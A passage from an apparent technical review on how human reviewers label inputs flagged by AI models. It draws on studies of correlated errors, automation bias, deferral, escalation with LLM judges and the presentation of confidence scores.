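The calculation also assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently of one another. This is rarely true of flagged inputs, because some are harder than others for everyone. Suppose every reviewer gets the easier half right and is right 60% of the time on the harder half. Each reviewer still averages 80%, but the majority is right on only 82.4% of inputs. If all three misjudge the same fifth of the inputs, the majority is right no more often than a single reviewer.

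Kohli measures this loss with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here *k* is the number of labellers and *φ* is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. In the example with easy and hard halves, *φ* is 0.25, so three reviewers are equivalent to two independent ones.

Kohli applied the formula to nine language models from seven model families, since some developers now use panels of models in place of human labellers. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth only 2.2 independent votes. The majority would have been right about 94% of the time if the models' errors had been independent, but it was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%). Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the pairs, although "wrong"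 here only means differing from the most common human answer. Weighting the votes by each model's estimated error rates did not help, as one standard method scored 70.7%. Li and colleagues found that even 32 models were worth only about two votes by the same measure.

Kohli's estimate for people is higher, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes from ten labels. But it comes from labels drawn at random from the pooled answers of 100 people, so it reflects the difficulty of the sentences, not habits that particular colleagues share, for example from being trained by the same person.

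### When every reviewer sees the same AI suggestion

Showing every reviewer the model's answer gives them a common source of error. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 people. In the main part, participants marked which of 20 themes appeared in 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

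Among people who worked unaided, the majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4, a language model, had suggested, compared with 81% to 87% among people who saw the suggestions. Unanimous support rose from 8% to 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted on screen. A manager who saw only the final labels might take this agreement as a sign of reliability.

The suggestions also made the model look better than it was. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, which combines precision (the share of its labels that are right) and recall (the share of the right labels that it finds). Its average F1 was 0.47 against the majority labels of people working unaided and 0.79 against the majority labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The task was subjective, so some suggested labels that the unaided group didn't use may have been reasonable.

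Showing reviewers the model's answer can make voting less useful. Suppose the three reviewers who are each right 80% of the time all see the model's answer to a flagged input, and that answer is wrong half the time. If each reviewer accepts it unchecked half the time, a single reviewer is right 65% of the time and a majority of three 66.2%. The two extra reviewers add about one percentage point, compared with nearly ten when the reviewers work independently.

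### One skilled analyst or several

Voting can also reduce accuracy when reviewers differ in skill. If an expert who is right 90% of the time votes with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time, so the operator would do better to ask the expert alone.

*Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies* (Chung, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports some evidence of this from two case studies at a large financial company. Ten security analysts labelled emails that might be leaking confidential data. Under privacy rules, the analysts could not see the text of the emails or the contents of attachments, so they relied on details such as subject lines and file names.

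In the first study, each analyst labelled 20 emails in each of eight rounds. Three analysts each trained their own model, two swapped models halfway through, and five labelled the same emails to train one model together. Neither the group's model nor the swapped models did better than the individually trained ones. Agreement within the group was low and tended to fall over time.

This was not a fair test of majority voting, however, because the group's label was "anomalous" if two of the five analysts said so. If each analyst wrongly marks 20% of normal emails, at least two of the five will wrongly mark the same email 26% of the time, so the group's rule could produce more false alarms than one analyst working alone. A true majority would wrongly mark only 6% of normal emails.

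In the second study, every analyst worked alone, and Chung and colleagues checked the labels against those of investigators who had read the full emails. They divided the analysts according to how well the resulting models performed. The stronger group gave more correct labels but was less confident in them. The weaker group was right less than half the time in most rounds, so a vote among its members could have been less accurate than one member's label. Across all the analysts, higher confidence was correlated with fewer correct labels (−0.55).

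An operator who gave more weight to confident analysts would have favoured the wrong people. Chung and colleagues recommend testing analysts before using their labels, and training them if necessary. Because there were only ten analysts, the size of these differences is uncertain, but a short test on cases with known answers is a small burden compared with months of bad labels.

When no one person is best on every input, the system can send each input to the person most likely to label it correctly. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested this with three simulated experts, who were each knowledgeable about four of ten image classes and labeled about 44% of all images correctly. Choosing an expert for each image gave higher accuracy than picking one at random.

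To choose well among experts, the system needs a record of each one's mistakes. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, trained a model to predict when an expert will be right, starting from as few as 20 past labels per expert. As the number of labels grew, their system's performance quickly approached that of a system given all of the experts' labels. But the experts were synthetic, and each was always right on eight of the ten classes and always wrong on the other two. A real reviewer's mistakes are likely to follow a much more complex pattern.

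### Independent review with escalation

Operators can also keep their best reviewers for disputed cases. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes such a system at Meta. The system checks conversations between customers and AI agents that answer for businesses. Reviewers need to determine, for example, whether the agent completed the customer's task and, if not, whether the agent was at fault or the business hadn't supplied the necessary information.

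A language model judge and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation independently. If they agree, their label is final. If they disagree, the conversation goes to a stronger reviewer, who sees both labels and the judge's reasoning before deciding. Top annotators then audit a sample of the decisions, and a small group of experts can overrule them. The first reviewer never sees the judge's answer, which avoids the problem that Schroeder and colleagues found.

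If the judge and the first reviewer are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 64% of conversations, both be wrong on 4%, and disagree on 32%. A senior reviewer who is right on 90% of the disputed cases would bring overall accuracy to 92.8%. The senior reviewer never sees the 4% where both are wrong, so only the audits can catch those errors. That share grows if the judge and the first reviewer tend to make the same mistakes.

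Luo and Gao report how well each arrangement identified completed tasks for two business agents. Precision is the share of conversations labelled "completed" that really were, and recall is the share of completed tasks that the labels identified.

| Agent | Labels from | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Judge alone | 66.7% | 53.8% | 75.6% |
| A | Human reviewer alone | 51.3% | 73.1% | 67.9% |
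| A | Combined process | 71.4% | 76.9% | 82.1% |
| B | Judge alone | 55.8% | 68.6% | 75.0% |
| B | Human reviewer alone | 56.1% | 51.4% | 75.0% |
| B | Combined process | 67.6% | 71.4% | 81.7% |

The combined process did best on every measure, and its accuracy was more than six percentage points higher than that of the judge or the reviewer alone. Part of the gain may come from the senior reviewers' skill, since the comparison does not show how they would have done alone. Luo and Gao give no margins of error, and the differences could amount to only a few conversations. The percentages for agent A exactly match a sample of 78 conversations in which the combined process was right on 64 and the judge on 59.

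The figures for agent A also imply that a third of the tasks were completed. Labelling every conversation "not completed" would therefore have been right 67% of the time, about as often as the human reviewers were. The reviewers were still useful because they found 73% of the completed tasks, but their labels were wrong about a third of the time, too often to be treated as the truth.

Luo and Gao also tracked the *net detection rate*, the share of real cases a labeller catches minus the share of other conversations it wrongly marks. A perfect labeller scores 1, and one who guesses scores 0. The judge had been in use for over a year when they first audited its ability to detect failures that were the agent's own fault, and it scored −0.022. People had been correcting the judge's mistakes, which hid the problem.

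Over the next four and a half months, the judge's score rose by 0.55 on this measure and by 0.17 to 0.28 on three others. The human reviewers improved by 0.11 to 0.16. Meta changed its guidelines, its judge and its reviewer training during this period, so nobody can tell which change was responsible. The scores then levelled off for ten weeks. After that, the reviewers' labels always matched the auditors'. Luo and Gao treat this as a sign that the audit could no longer measure the reviewers, not that the reviewers had become perfect.

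Every two weeks Meta also tests its reviewers on conversations with agreed labels, and it has reassigned reviewers more than 70 times based on the results. When the system's scores drop, staff check the labels, the guidelines and the judge for the cause. One such investigation raised the share of knowledge gaps caught on one product from 24% to 81%.

### Asking for information instead of a verdict

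In all these arrangements, the authority's answer replaces the model's. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can discard useful information from the model. An emergency doctor may have heard a patient's history while the model has analysed the patient's vital signs, and a system that chooses between their verdicts doesn't combine the evidence.

They illustrate this with four equally likely diagnoses, numbered 0 to 3. The model's evidence narrows the answer to {0, 2} or {1, 3}, and the doctor's evidence narrows it to {0, 1} or {2, 3}. Each can only guess between two diagnoses, so each is right half the time, and no rule for choosing between their guesses can do better. But if the doctor passes on the evidence instead of a guess, the answer is certain. For example, if the model's evidence leaves 0 or 2 and the doctor's leaves 2 or 3, the diagnosis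 must be 2.

The *learning to ask* method trains two models. A standard model uses only the ordinary input, and an enriched model also uses whatever the expert provides, such as a test result or a degree of certainty. When queries are limited, the best rule is to ask about the inputs where the expert's information is expected to reduce the error most, which are not always those on which the standard model is least certain. If asking would raise accuracy from 60% to 65% on one kind of input and from 75% to 95% on another, the queries should go to the second kind. Ordinary deferral is the special case in which the enriched model repeats the expert's verdict.

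Pugnana and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, where the simulated expert and the model each saw two of four useful features. Learning to ask clearly beat deferral when the system consulted the expert on more than half the inputs. One version, which trained the enriched model first, did worse than deferral when queries were rare because it relied too heavily on the expert. Training all the parts together avoided this problem.

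They then used about 4,400 chest X-rays, each labelled by at least three physicians for four conditions. When the simulated expert gave only a verdict of healthy or not healthy, learning to ask did no better than deferral. When the expert gave a probability for each condition, accuracy was up to about 5% higher, with queries on 90% of the images.

However, the comparison probably overstates the benefit of the richer answers. The probabilities were the shares of physicians who had reported each condition, so they combined several opinions, while the verdict simulated a single physician's opinion. Some of the gain may come from consulting more people rather than from asking a better question. The team outperformed both the expert alone and the model alone only when the system asked about at least 95% of the images, which would save the physicians very little work.

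Asking for information has other drawbacks. The operator needs training examples that include the expert's information, and records of past verdicts will often lack it. A model gives the final answer, so the person can no longer overrule it. The enriched model also cannot name a novel class, so someone still has to do that.

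## Whether the labeller should see the flag and the model's answer

Pugnana and colleagues had the person pass information to the model. Most systems also pass information the other way, and the operator has to decide how much. Lukina and colleagues' framework sends the authority the network's prediction with every flagged image. An operator could instead send only the image.

Labellers who see the flag learn that the input is probably hard, but not which label is right. The model's answer, such as "no animal present", suggests a label but is often wrong on flagged inputs. In the earlier example of 600 flagged inputs a day, it was wrong half the time.

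People may follow a wrong answer because of automation bias, which applies only to answers from machines, or because of *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, whatever its source. Experiments on labelling rarely separate the two, since the first answer usually comes from a machine.

### The two messages tested separately

Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people online and taught them to look for animals in wildlife-camera photographs. Each person practised on ten images with the model's help and then judged 80 more. The AI models had deferred on all 80, but the researchers did not tell participants this. The screen showed only that the model had deferred for 20 photographs, only the model's prediction for another 20, both messages for 20, and neither for the remaining 20. Different participants saw different messages with the same photograph.

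Accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% with the deferral notice alone. The reported averages imply about 56.5% with the prediction alone and about 59% with both. These figures are far below the volunteers' 96.1% on ordinary photographs because the system deferred only about 1% of images, and those were very hard.

Wrong predictions changed accuracy more than right ones. When the model was right, showing its prediction alone raised participants' accuracy by 5.1 percentage points. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 8.7 points to 41.9%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

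Participants seem to have followed right and wrong predictions equally readily. Without any message, they already agreed with the model 69.6% of the time when it was right and 44.9% of the time when it was wrong. A prediction can only change the minds of people who would otherwise have disagreed, about 30% in the first case and 55% in the second. In both cases, accuracy changed by about a sixth of that share. Wrong predictions had the larger effect on accuracy because there were more correct judgements to spoil than mistakes to fix.

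If people do switch equally often in both cases, a simple formula gives the effect of showing them the answer:

accuracy after seeing the answer = *h* + *s* × (*m* − *h*)

Here *h* is the person's accuracy without help, *m* is the model's accuracy on the same inputs, and *s* is the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the model's answer. With *h* = 58.4%, *m* = 50% and *s* = 1/6, the predicted accuracy is 57.0%, close to the observed figure. Seeing the model's answer pulls the person's accuracy towards the model's, so it helps only if the model is more accurate than the person. But a good deferral rule, like Mozannar and Sontag's, sends people the inputs on which the model is less accurate than they are. Showing them the model's answer on those inputs will lower their accuracy unless they can tell when the model is right.

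The size of the harm in this experiment depends partly on its design. Bondi and colleagues chose the 80 photographs so that the model was right on exactly half, but it was right on 57.7% of all the images that the system deferred. At that rate, showing the prediction would lower accuracy by 0.7 points instead of 1.8, if the gains when the model was right and the losses when it was wrong stayed the same. Under the same assumption, showing the prediction would start to help once the model was right on more than 63% of images.

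Participants also relied on the prediction more when they were unsure, as people who label flagged inputs often will be. Showing it increased their agreement with the model by 11.6 points for low-confidence judgements and 4.5 points for confident ones. The deferral notice gave some protection. Participants who saw it next to a wrong prediction were right about half the time, as they were without the prediction.

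Bondi and colleagues suspect that the notice made people concentrate harder, but they did not measure how long people took. The notice appeared on only half the photographs, so it stood out. It may do less for a reviewer who knows that every input they receive is flagged. The researchers do not expect these exact results to hold for other data, other uses of AI or people with more expertise. Two specialists who worked with the Serengeti photographs also did better with the notice, though the combination of messages affected them slightly differently.

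### When the model withholds one answer out of three

The wildlife task had one question per photograph. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied a task with three questions per patient. They gave 259 clinicians written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure (severe shortness of breath) and asked them to choose treatments. The three common causes of acute respiratory failure are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. A patient can have any combination of them or none, and each cause has its own standard treatment.

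Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with a model that scored each possible cause from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were likely to mislead them.

Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses, rather than a real monitor, to choose which of the model's 135 predictions to withhold. They selected 28, nearly all of them wrong, but included a few correct ones (about 11%) because a real monitor would also withhold some correct answers. The experiment therefore measures how clinicians respond to an unusually good deferral rule. The table gives the results for those 28 predictions.

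| | No AI | Misleading scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the misleading scores. The difference in accuracy between 62% and 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was. Jabbour and colleagues note that missing a treatment may harm these patients more than giving an unnecessary one. All the clinicians treated the cases without AI first, so tiredness may also have contributed.

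The clinicians may have taken the model's deferral to mean "no disease". Before continuing, they had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, but some may not have fully understood this. Another possible reason is that the conditions with scores came to mind more easily. Suppose a patient has both pneumonia and heart failure, and the screen shows a score of 90 for pneumonia and a deferral for heart failure. Pneumonia explains the shortness of breath, and nothing on the screen suggests a second cause.

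Missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in their practice, and from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had. Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether this difference was statistically significant. The experienced group also had a higher proportion of men, older people and physicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference.

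An operator could avoid showing only some of the three scores by hiding all of them whenever the model defers on one. The study did not test this approach, and it would hide useful information, since the scores the model showed were right 91% of the time on average.

Withholding the model's answer on some inputs can also change how people respond to its other answers. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. For one group, the AI gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. Both groups received sound advice on the last two.

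People who rated their own financial skills highly switched to the AI's recommendation in 53.3% of choices on those last two decisions if it had sometimes been silent, compared with 38.2% if it had always given advice. For everyone else, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues think silence spared confident people the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against their own judgement. But when the AI was silent for one group, the group that always got advice was told to choose a particular good option, even if they had already picked an equally good one. That may have made confident people in that group less patient with the AI.

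### Suggestions on every input

Many labelling tools show the model's answer for every input and ask a person to check it. This is known as *pre-annotation*, and its main attraction is speed.

Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions did not make people faster. In their main experiment, people took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them. Some of the extra time was probably spent answering an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were. But people had to read the excerpt either way, so a suggested theme could save them little work. Those who saw suggestions said they understood the task better, but they did no better on questions that tested their understanding.

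GPT-4's suggestions changed which themes appeared to be common. People working alone marked "basing decisions on data" as a motive for vaccination in 4 of the 200 excerpts, while people who saw the suggestions marked it in 19. A health department would draw different conclusions from the two sets of labels.

Schroeder and colleagues also tested whether showing people suggestions from Llama, another language model, would inflate Llama's measured performance, as had happened with GPT-4. Llama's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when they scored it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The two models agreed less than that (0.62), which suggests that people tended to follow whichever model they saw. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

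Other results do not fit a simple account in which people anchor on whatever they see. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The screen attributed each figure to an AI, but the researchers had prepared the figures themselves. The first three figures were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half. If first impressions of the AI mattered, the first group should have accepted more errors later, but the two groups performed about the same on the remaining seven tables. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference either.

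Participants caught 82% of mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Many people who accepted a wrong figure may not have known enough to reject it. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they could not measure how many of these mistakes people would have made anyway.

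People's attitudes mattered too. Participants who viewed AI favourably missed more errors, while sceptics rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall.

When participants had to type in the correct value after rejecting a figure, they rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, so accuracy changed little. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the answers and another correct them. The extra work matters more for flagged inputs, where the model is often wrong. If accepting its answer takes one click and correcting it takes several, a wrong answer is easier to accept than to fix.

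Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, found that a model's suggestions did save time on a different task, annotating surveillance-style videos. Eighteen volunteers marked when events began and ended, labelled each event and judged whether it was normal. Each person worked on five videos with suggestions and five without. The suggestions cut the average time per video from 190 to 146 seconds, or 23%. Marking several events from scratch takes much more work than choosing a theme, so there was more time to save.

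They also accepted only 24% of the model's suggested segments unchanged and gave about half of all the suggested segments a different label. People disagreed about the labels almost as much with suggestions as without them. The main change was that they agreed more closely on when events began and ended. This may be a benefit, because small differences in where people place a boundary often mean nothing.

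Gutiérrez and colleagues warn that this does not rule out anchoring. The volunteers never deleted a suggested segment, so they may have been adjusting the model's version of events instead of forming their own. The study is also too small to rule out subtle changes in how people interpret the videos.

### Evidence without an answer

Operators can also show labellers the evidence a model found but hide its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with people who checked the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. People took over when its confidence was 62% or lower, which happened for 280 of 1,918 sentences. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, while a majority vote of people working without help was right on 71.3%.

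Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. Individual accuracy was 69.3% without help. Only the display with the search results and selected quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, produced a statistically significant improvement, to 73.3%. This evidence raised accuracy when the AI's hidden verdict was right and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong.

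People who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict together were right on 84% to 86% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. But they made significantly more mistakes when the AI was wrong, so their overall accuracy was not significantly better. Showing two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts avoided this overreliance but did not improve accuracy.

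The system was right on 91.3% of all sentences when people handled the low-confidence ones with the help of the evidence, compared with 89.3% when people had no help and 87.7% for the AI alone. Practice may explain some of the difference between 91.3% and 89.3%, because the labels made with evidence came from a later round that was open to people who had already done the task.

Practice changed the results. By the third round, the average accuracy of unaided people across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing the evidence no longer helped, and showing the full output with its confidence now reduced accuracy. A display that helps new reviewers may therefore make the same people less accurate a few months later.

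### Keeping "I don't know" as an option

Labellers need to be able to say that none of the known classes fits, as with a novel class, or that they cannot tell.

Seeing an AI answer can make people much less likely to say they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In one experiment, people declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could ask for its answer. In another, the AI's answer appeared on the screen automatically, and the share who declined fell from 35% to 1%. Even when each correct answer earned ten cents and each wrong one lost ten cents, the share fell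 from 39% to 7%.

In an experiment that also measured confidence, people with access to AI were far more confident (76 compared with 30) but gave fewer correct answers (10% compared with 28%). Their accuracy was lower partly because the researchers chose questions that the AI got wrong. The fall in "I don't know" responses is still a problem for labelling, because those responses can alert the operator to a new class or to an input that needs an expert. An operator could ask the labeller whether any known class fits before showing the model's answer, although Marcoccia and colleagues did not test this.

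### Choosing what to show

The safest starting point is to have people label flagged inputs without seeing the model's answer. People are supposed to be more accurate than the model on these inputs, and some systems also rely on the labels being independent of the model's answer. For example, if a labeller accepts a wrong prediction, Lukina and colleagues' framework wrongly records the flag as a false alarm and may raise its threshold as a result.

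Random checks of unflagged inputs need independent labels too. In the earlier example, the model is right on about 98% of these inputs. Labellers who saw its answers would have good reason to trust them and could easily miss the few errors that the checks are meant to find.

Showing only the flag is easy and cheap, and it helped in Bondi and colleagues' experiment. It makes most sense when flagged inputs arrive mixed with routine ones and the labeller answers a single question about each. When a label has several parts, the results from Jabbour and colleagues are a reason for caution, especially since explaining what a deferral meant did not prevent the problem.

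Operators can also ask for a first judgement and then show the model's answer, which researchers call the judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) explains that comparing people's first and final judgements lets researchers measure how much people rely on the AI. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels text by characteristics of the speaker, uses this order to avoid anchoring. Its model also caught examples that people had missed, such as an Italian remark that something "doesn't look vegetarian", which pointed to a vegetarian speaker.

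Making a first judgement does not stop people from changing their minds when they see advice. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, all the participants chose before they saw any advice, and many then switched. The advice in that experiment was always sound, but the model's answer on a flagged input often will not be.

Suppose a task has two classes, the model is right on half of the 600 flagged inputs, and the reviewer is right on 90% whether or not the model is. They will disagree on 300 inputs. If the reviewer then sees the model's answers, switching to them would fix a mistake on 30 of those inputs and introduce one on the other 270. Showing the answers therefore improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more than nine times as likely to switch when the model is right as when it is wrong. A reviewer who is right on only 60% of the inputs would need to be more than 1.5 times as likely,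 so skilled reviewers have less to gain from seeing the model's answers. Luo and Gao's system avoids the problem by sending disagreements to someone else.

Showing the model's answer from the start can still save a lot of work when an answer takes much longer to produce than to check, as with the video segments. It can also help when the answer includes information the labeller doesn't have, provided the labeller can check it.

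*ROBoto2* (2025) describes a tool that meets these conditions. Experts use it to assess the risk of bias in clinical trials. They see all of the model's output and can change any of it. They reported using the time they saved to find and judge evidence. The developers can count the changes, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the model's output influences the answers experts leave unchanged.

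An operator who is unsure which display to use can assign flagged inputs to the two at random and have a trusted reviewer check the labels. Detecting a small difference takes many inputs. If accuracy is 90% with one display and 87% with the other, the test needs about 1,800 inputs per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 600 flagged inputs a day, that takes six days, and the reviewer has to check every label. Results from Jain and colleagues' later rounds suggest that the test is worth repeating as labellers gain experience.

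## How people read a numerical confidence score

An operator can show labellers the confidence score behind a flag as well as the flag itself. The main reason to do so is that the score can affect how much effort labellers put into each input and, if the model's answer is also shown, whether they accept that answer. Labellers don't need to see the score to know which inputs to label first, because software can sort the inputs by score. A chart of how often the model was wrong at each score is a better guide to whether it needs retraining than any single score.

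Systems produce several kinds of number, and they do not all point the same way:

| Example | What it measures | A higher number means the prediction is |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the label: 90% | The probability the model gives to its top class | More likely to be right |
| Confidence that the input is novel: 90% | How likely it is that no known class fits | More likely to be wrong |
| Distance: 1.2 | How far the input is from familiar examples, with no upper limit | More likely to be wrong |
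| Agreement: 9 of 10 | How many repeated answers from a language model match | More likely to be right |

A labeller who sees only "confidence: 90%" cannot tell whether to trust the prediction, and a distance of 1.2 means little on its own.

### Turning a score into a frequency

The operator can convert any of these numbers into a frequency by sorting past labelled flags into bands by score and counting the model's errors in each band. Suppose the authority has labelled 200 flagged inputs with distances between 1.0 and 1.2, and the model was wrong on 60 of them. For the next input in that band, the screen can show "about 30% of flags like this are errors" instead of "distance 1.13".

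An observed error rate is less certain when it comes from few flags. With 60 errors in 200 flags, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 24% to 37%. With 6 errors in 20 flags, it runs from 15% to 52%, which is too wide to be useful. Wider score bands accumulate labels faster, but they mix inputs with different error rates.

The count also depends on the labels. If labellers saw the model's answers and accepted 15 of the 60 wrong ones, the table would record 45 errors, and the displayed rate would fall to about 23%.

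Frequencies go out of date too. Retraining moves the clusters from which the monitor measures distance, so the operator has to start counting again. Even if the monitor stays the same, the frequencies change when the mix of inputs changes. In the earlier example of rare novel inputs, precision fell from 80% to below 4%. Labellers who relied on the old figure would expect about twenty times as many errors as there were. Using only recent labels reduces this problem but leaves fewer labels to count. At 600 flags a day, a band that receives a tenth of them takes more than three days to collect 200 labels.

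The 30% also holds only for flagged inputs. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a chosen way of grouping inputs, where the stated confidence equals the average frequency in each group. A score can therefore be right on average across all inputs and badly wrong for the flagged ones. Suppose a model gives 1,000 inputs a confidence of 90% and is right on 900 of them. A distance-based monitor flags 100 of the 1,000, and the model is wrong on half of those. The model is then right on 50% of the flagged inputs and 94% of the others, despite giving them all the same confidence. An operator who wants an accurate figure for flagged inputs has to calculate it from flagged inputs.

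### Whether people use the figure

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, compared ways of presenting confidence. Fifty people without diagnostic training judged whether 15 pictures of skin lesions showed cancer, saw a classifier's answer and then judged again. One group saw no confidence figure, one saw the classifier's raw percentage and one saw a calibrated percentage. A fourth group saw a description of 100 similar cases, including how many the classifier would call benign and how many of those would actually be benign.

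People switched to the classifier's answer more readily when it was more confident, but only with the description of 100 cases. Neither percentage had a detectable effect. The description did not protect people from wrong answers. When people who saw it had disagreed with a wrong answer, they switched to that answer in 12 of 21 cases, compared with 8 of 18 for people who saw no figure, a difference that could be due to chance. Cao and colleagues had checked the calibration on only 50 images, so the frequencies were uncertain.

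People often fail to notice when a confidence score is too high or too low. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 60% (underconfident), 70% (calibrated) or 80% (overconfident), depending on the group. Only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the problem. The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when it was calibrated, 7.2 when it was overconfident and 6.5 when it was underconfident.

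In another experiment with 126 people, the researchers told participants that the scores were miscalibrated and, after each practice task, whether they had been right. About three-quarters now recognised the miscalibration. But participants also lost trust in the AI's answers, including the correct ones, and the results did not significantly improve. Warning people that the scores are too high is therefore a poor substitute for correcting the scores.

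Other experiments have found less benefit from calibration. Nalisnick and colleagues describe one in which people did better with scores skewed towards over- or underconfidence, and another in which confidence scores helped whether or not they were calibrated. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI partners, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers. One explanation is that people distort probabilities when they act on them, as predicted by prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that people made better decisions after the researchers adjusted calibrated probabilities to allow for this distortion.

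### Learning what a score means from experience

Labellers who see the same kind of score every day might learn to correct it themselves. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI had chosen as the most common and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether their judgement was correct. The animation contained equal numbers of each colour, so the confidence score was the only useful evidence.

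The AI was right half the time in every condition, but the relationship between its confidence and its correctness differed between conditions. The table shows the typical score for right and wrong answers, and how often participants judged the AI correctly in the first and last ten trials.

| Condition | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
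|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Within 50 trials, people corrected for confidence scores that were too high or too low, but many did not correct for scores where high confidence meant a probable error. In that condition, 44% of participants were still right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each other condition.

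Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model based on *log-odds*. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not, so 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the logarithm of 4. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the accuracy that a person believes it has,

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

*b* is the person's baseline trust, and *w* is how strongly the person responds to the score. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the score at face value. Someone with *w* = 0 ignores the score, and someone with a negative *w* takes higher confidence as a sign that the AI is more likely to be wrong. At the start, the average participant had *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69, so they took a score of 50% to mean that the AI was right about 65% of the time.

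After each trial, the person compares the outcome with the belief. The surprise is 1 − *v* if the AI was right and 0 − *v* if it was wrong, and both numbers move in proportion to it:

new *b* = *b* + learning rate × surprise

new *w* = *w* + learning rate × surprise × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

The rates differ for *b* and *w*, and for right and wrong answers. Suppose the overconfident AI gives a score of 90% and is wrong. The average newcomer believed the answer was 89% likely to be right, so the surprise is −0.89. With the rates the researchers estimated for this case (0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*), *b* falls to 0.19 and *w* to 0.59. The next time the AI gives a score of 90%, the person reads it as about 82%.

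When the scores are reversed, *w* has to become negative. After a wrong answer, the people who managed this changed *w* about thirty times as fast as those who did not. The model matched 75% of participants' individual judgements.

The reversed condition resembles a display that labels a monitor's distance as "confidence", since a large distance means the prediction is probably wrong. A label such as "distance from familiar examples" might avoid this problem, but the experiment did not test one. Converting the distance into an error rate avoids the problem, and the labeller doesn't have to learn anything.

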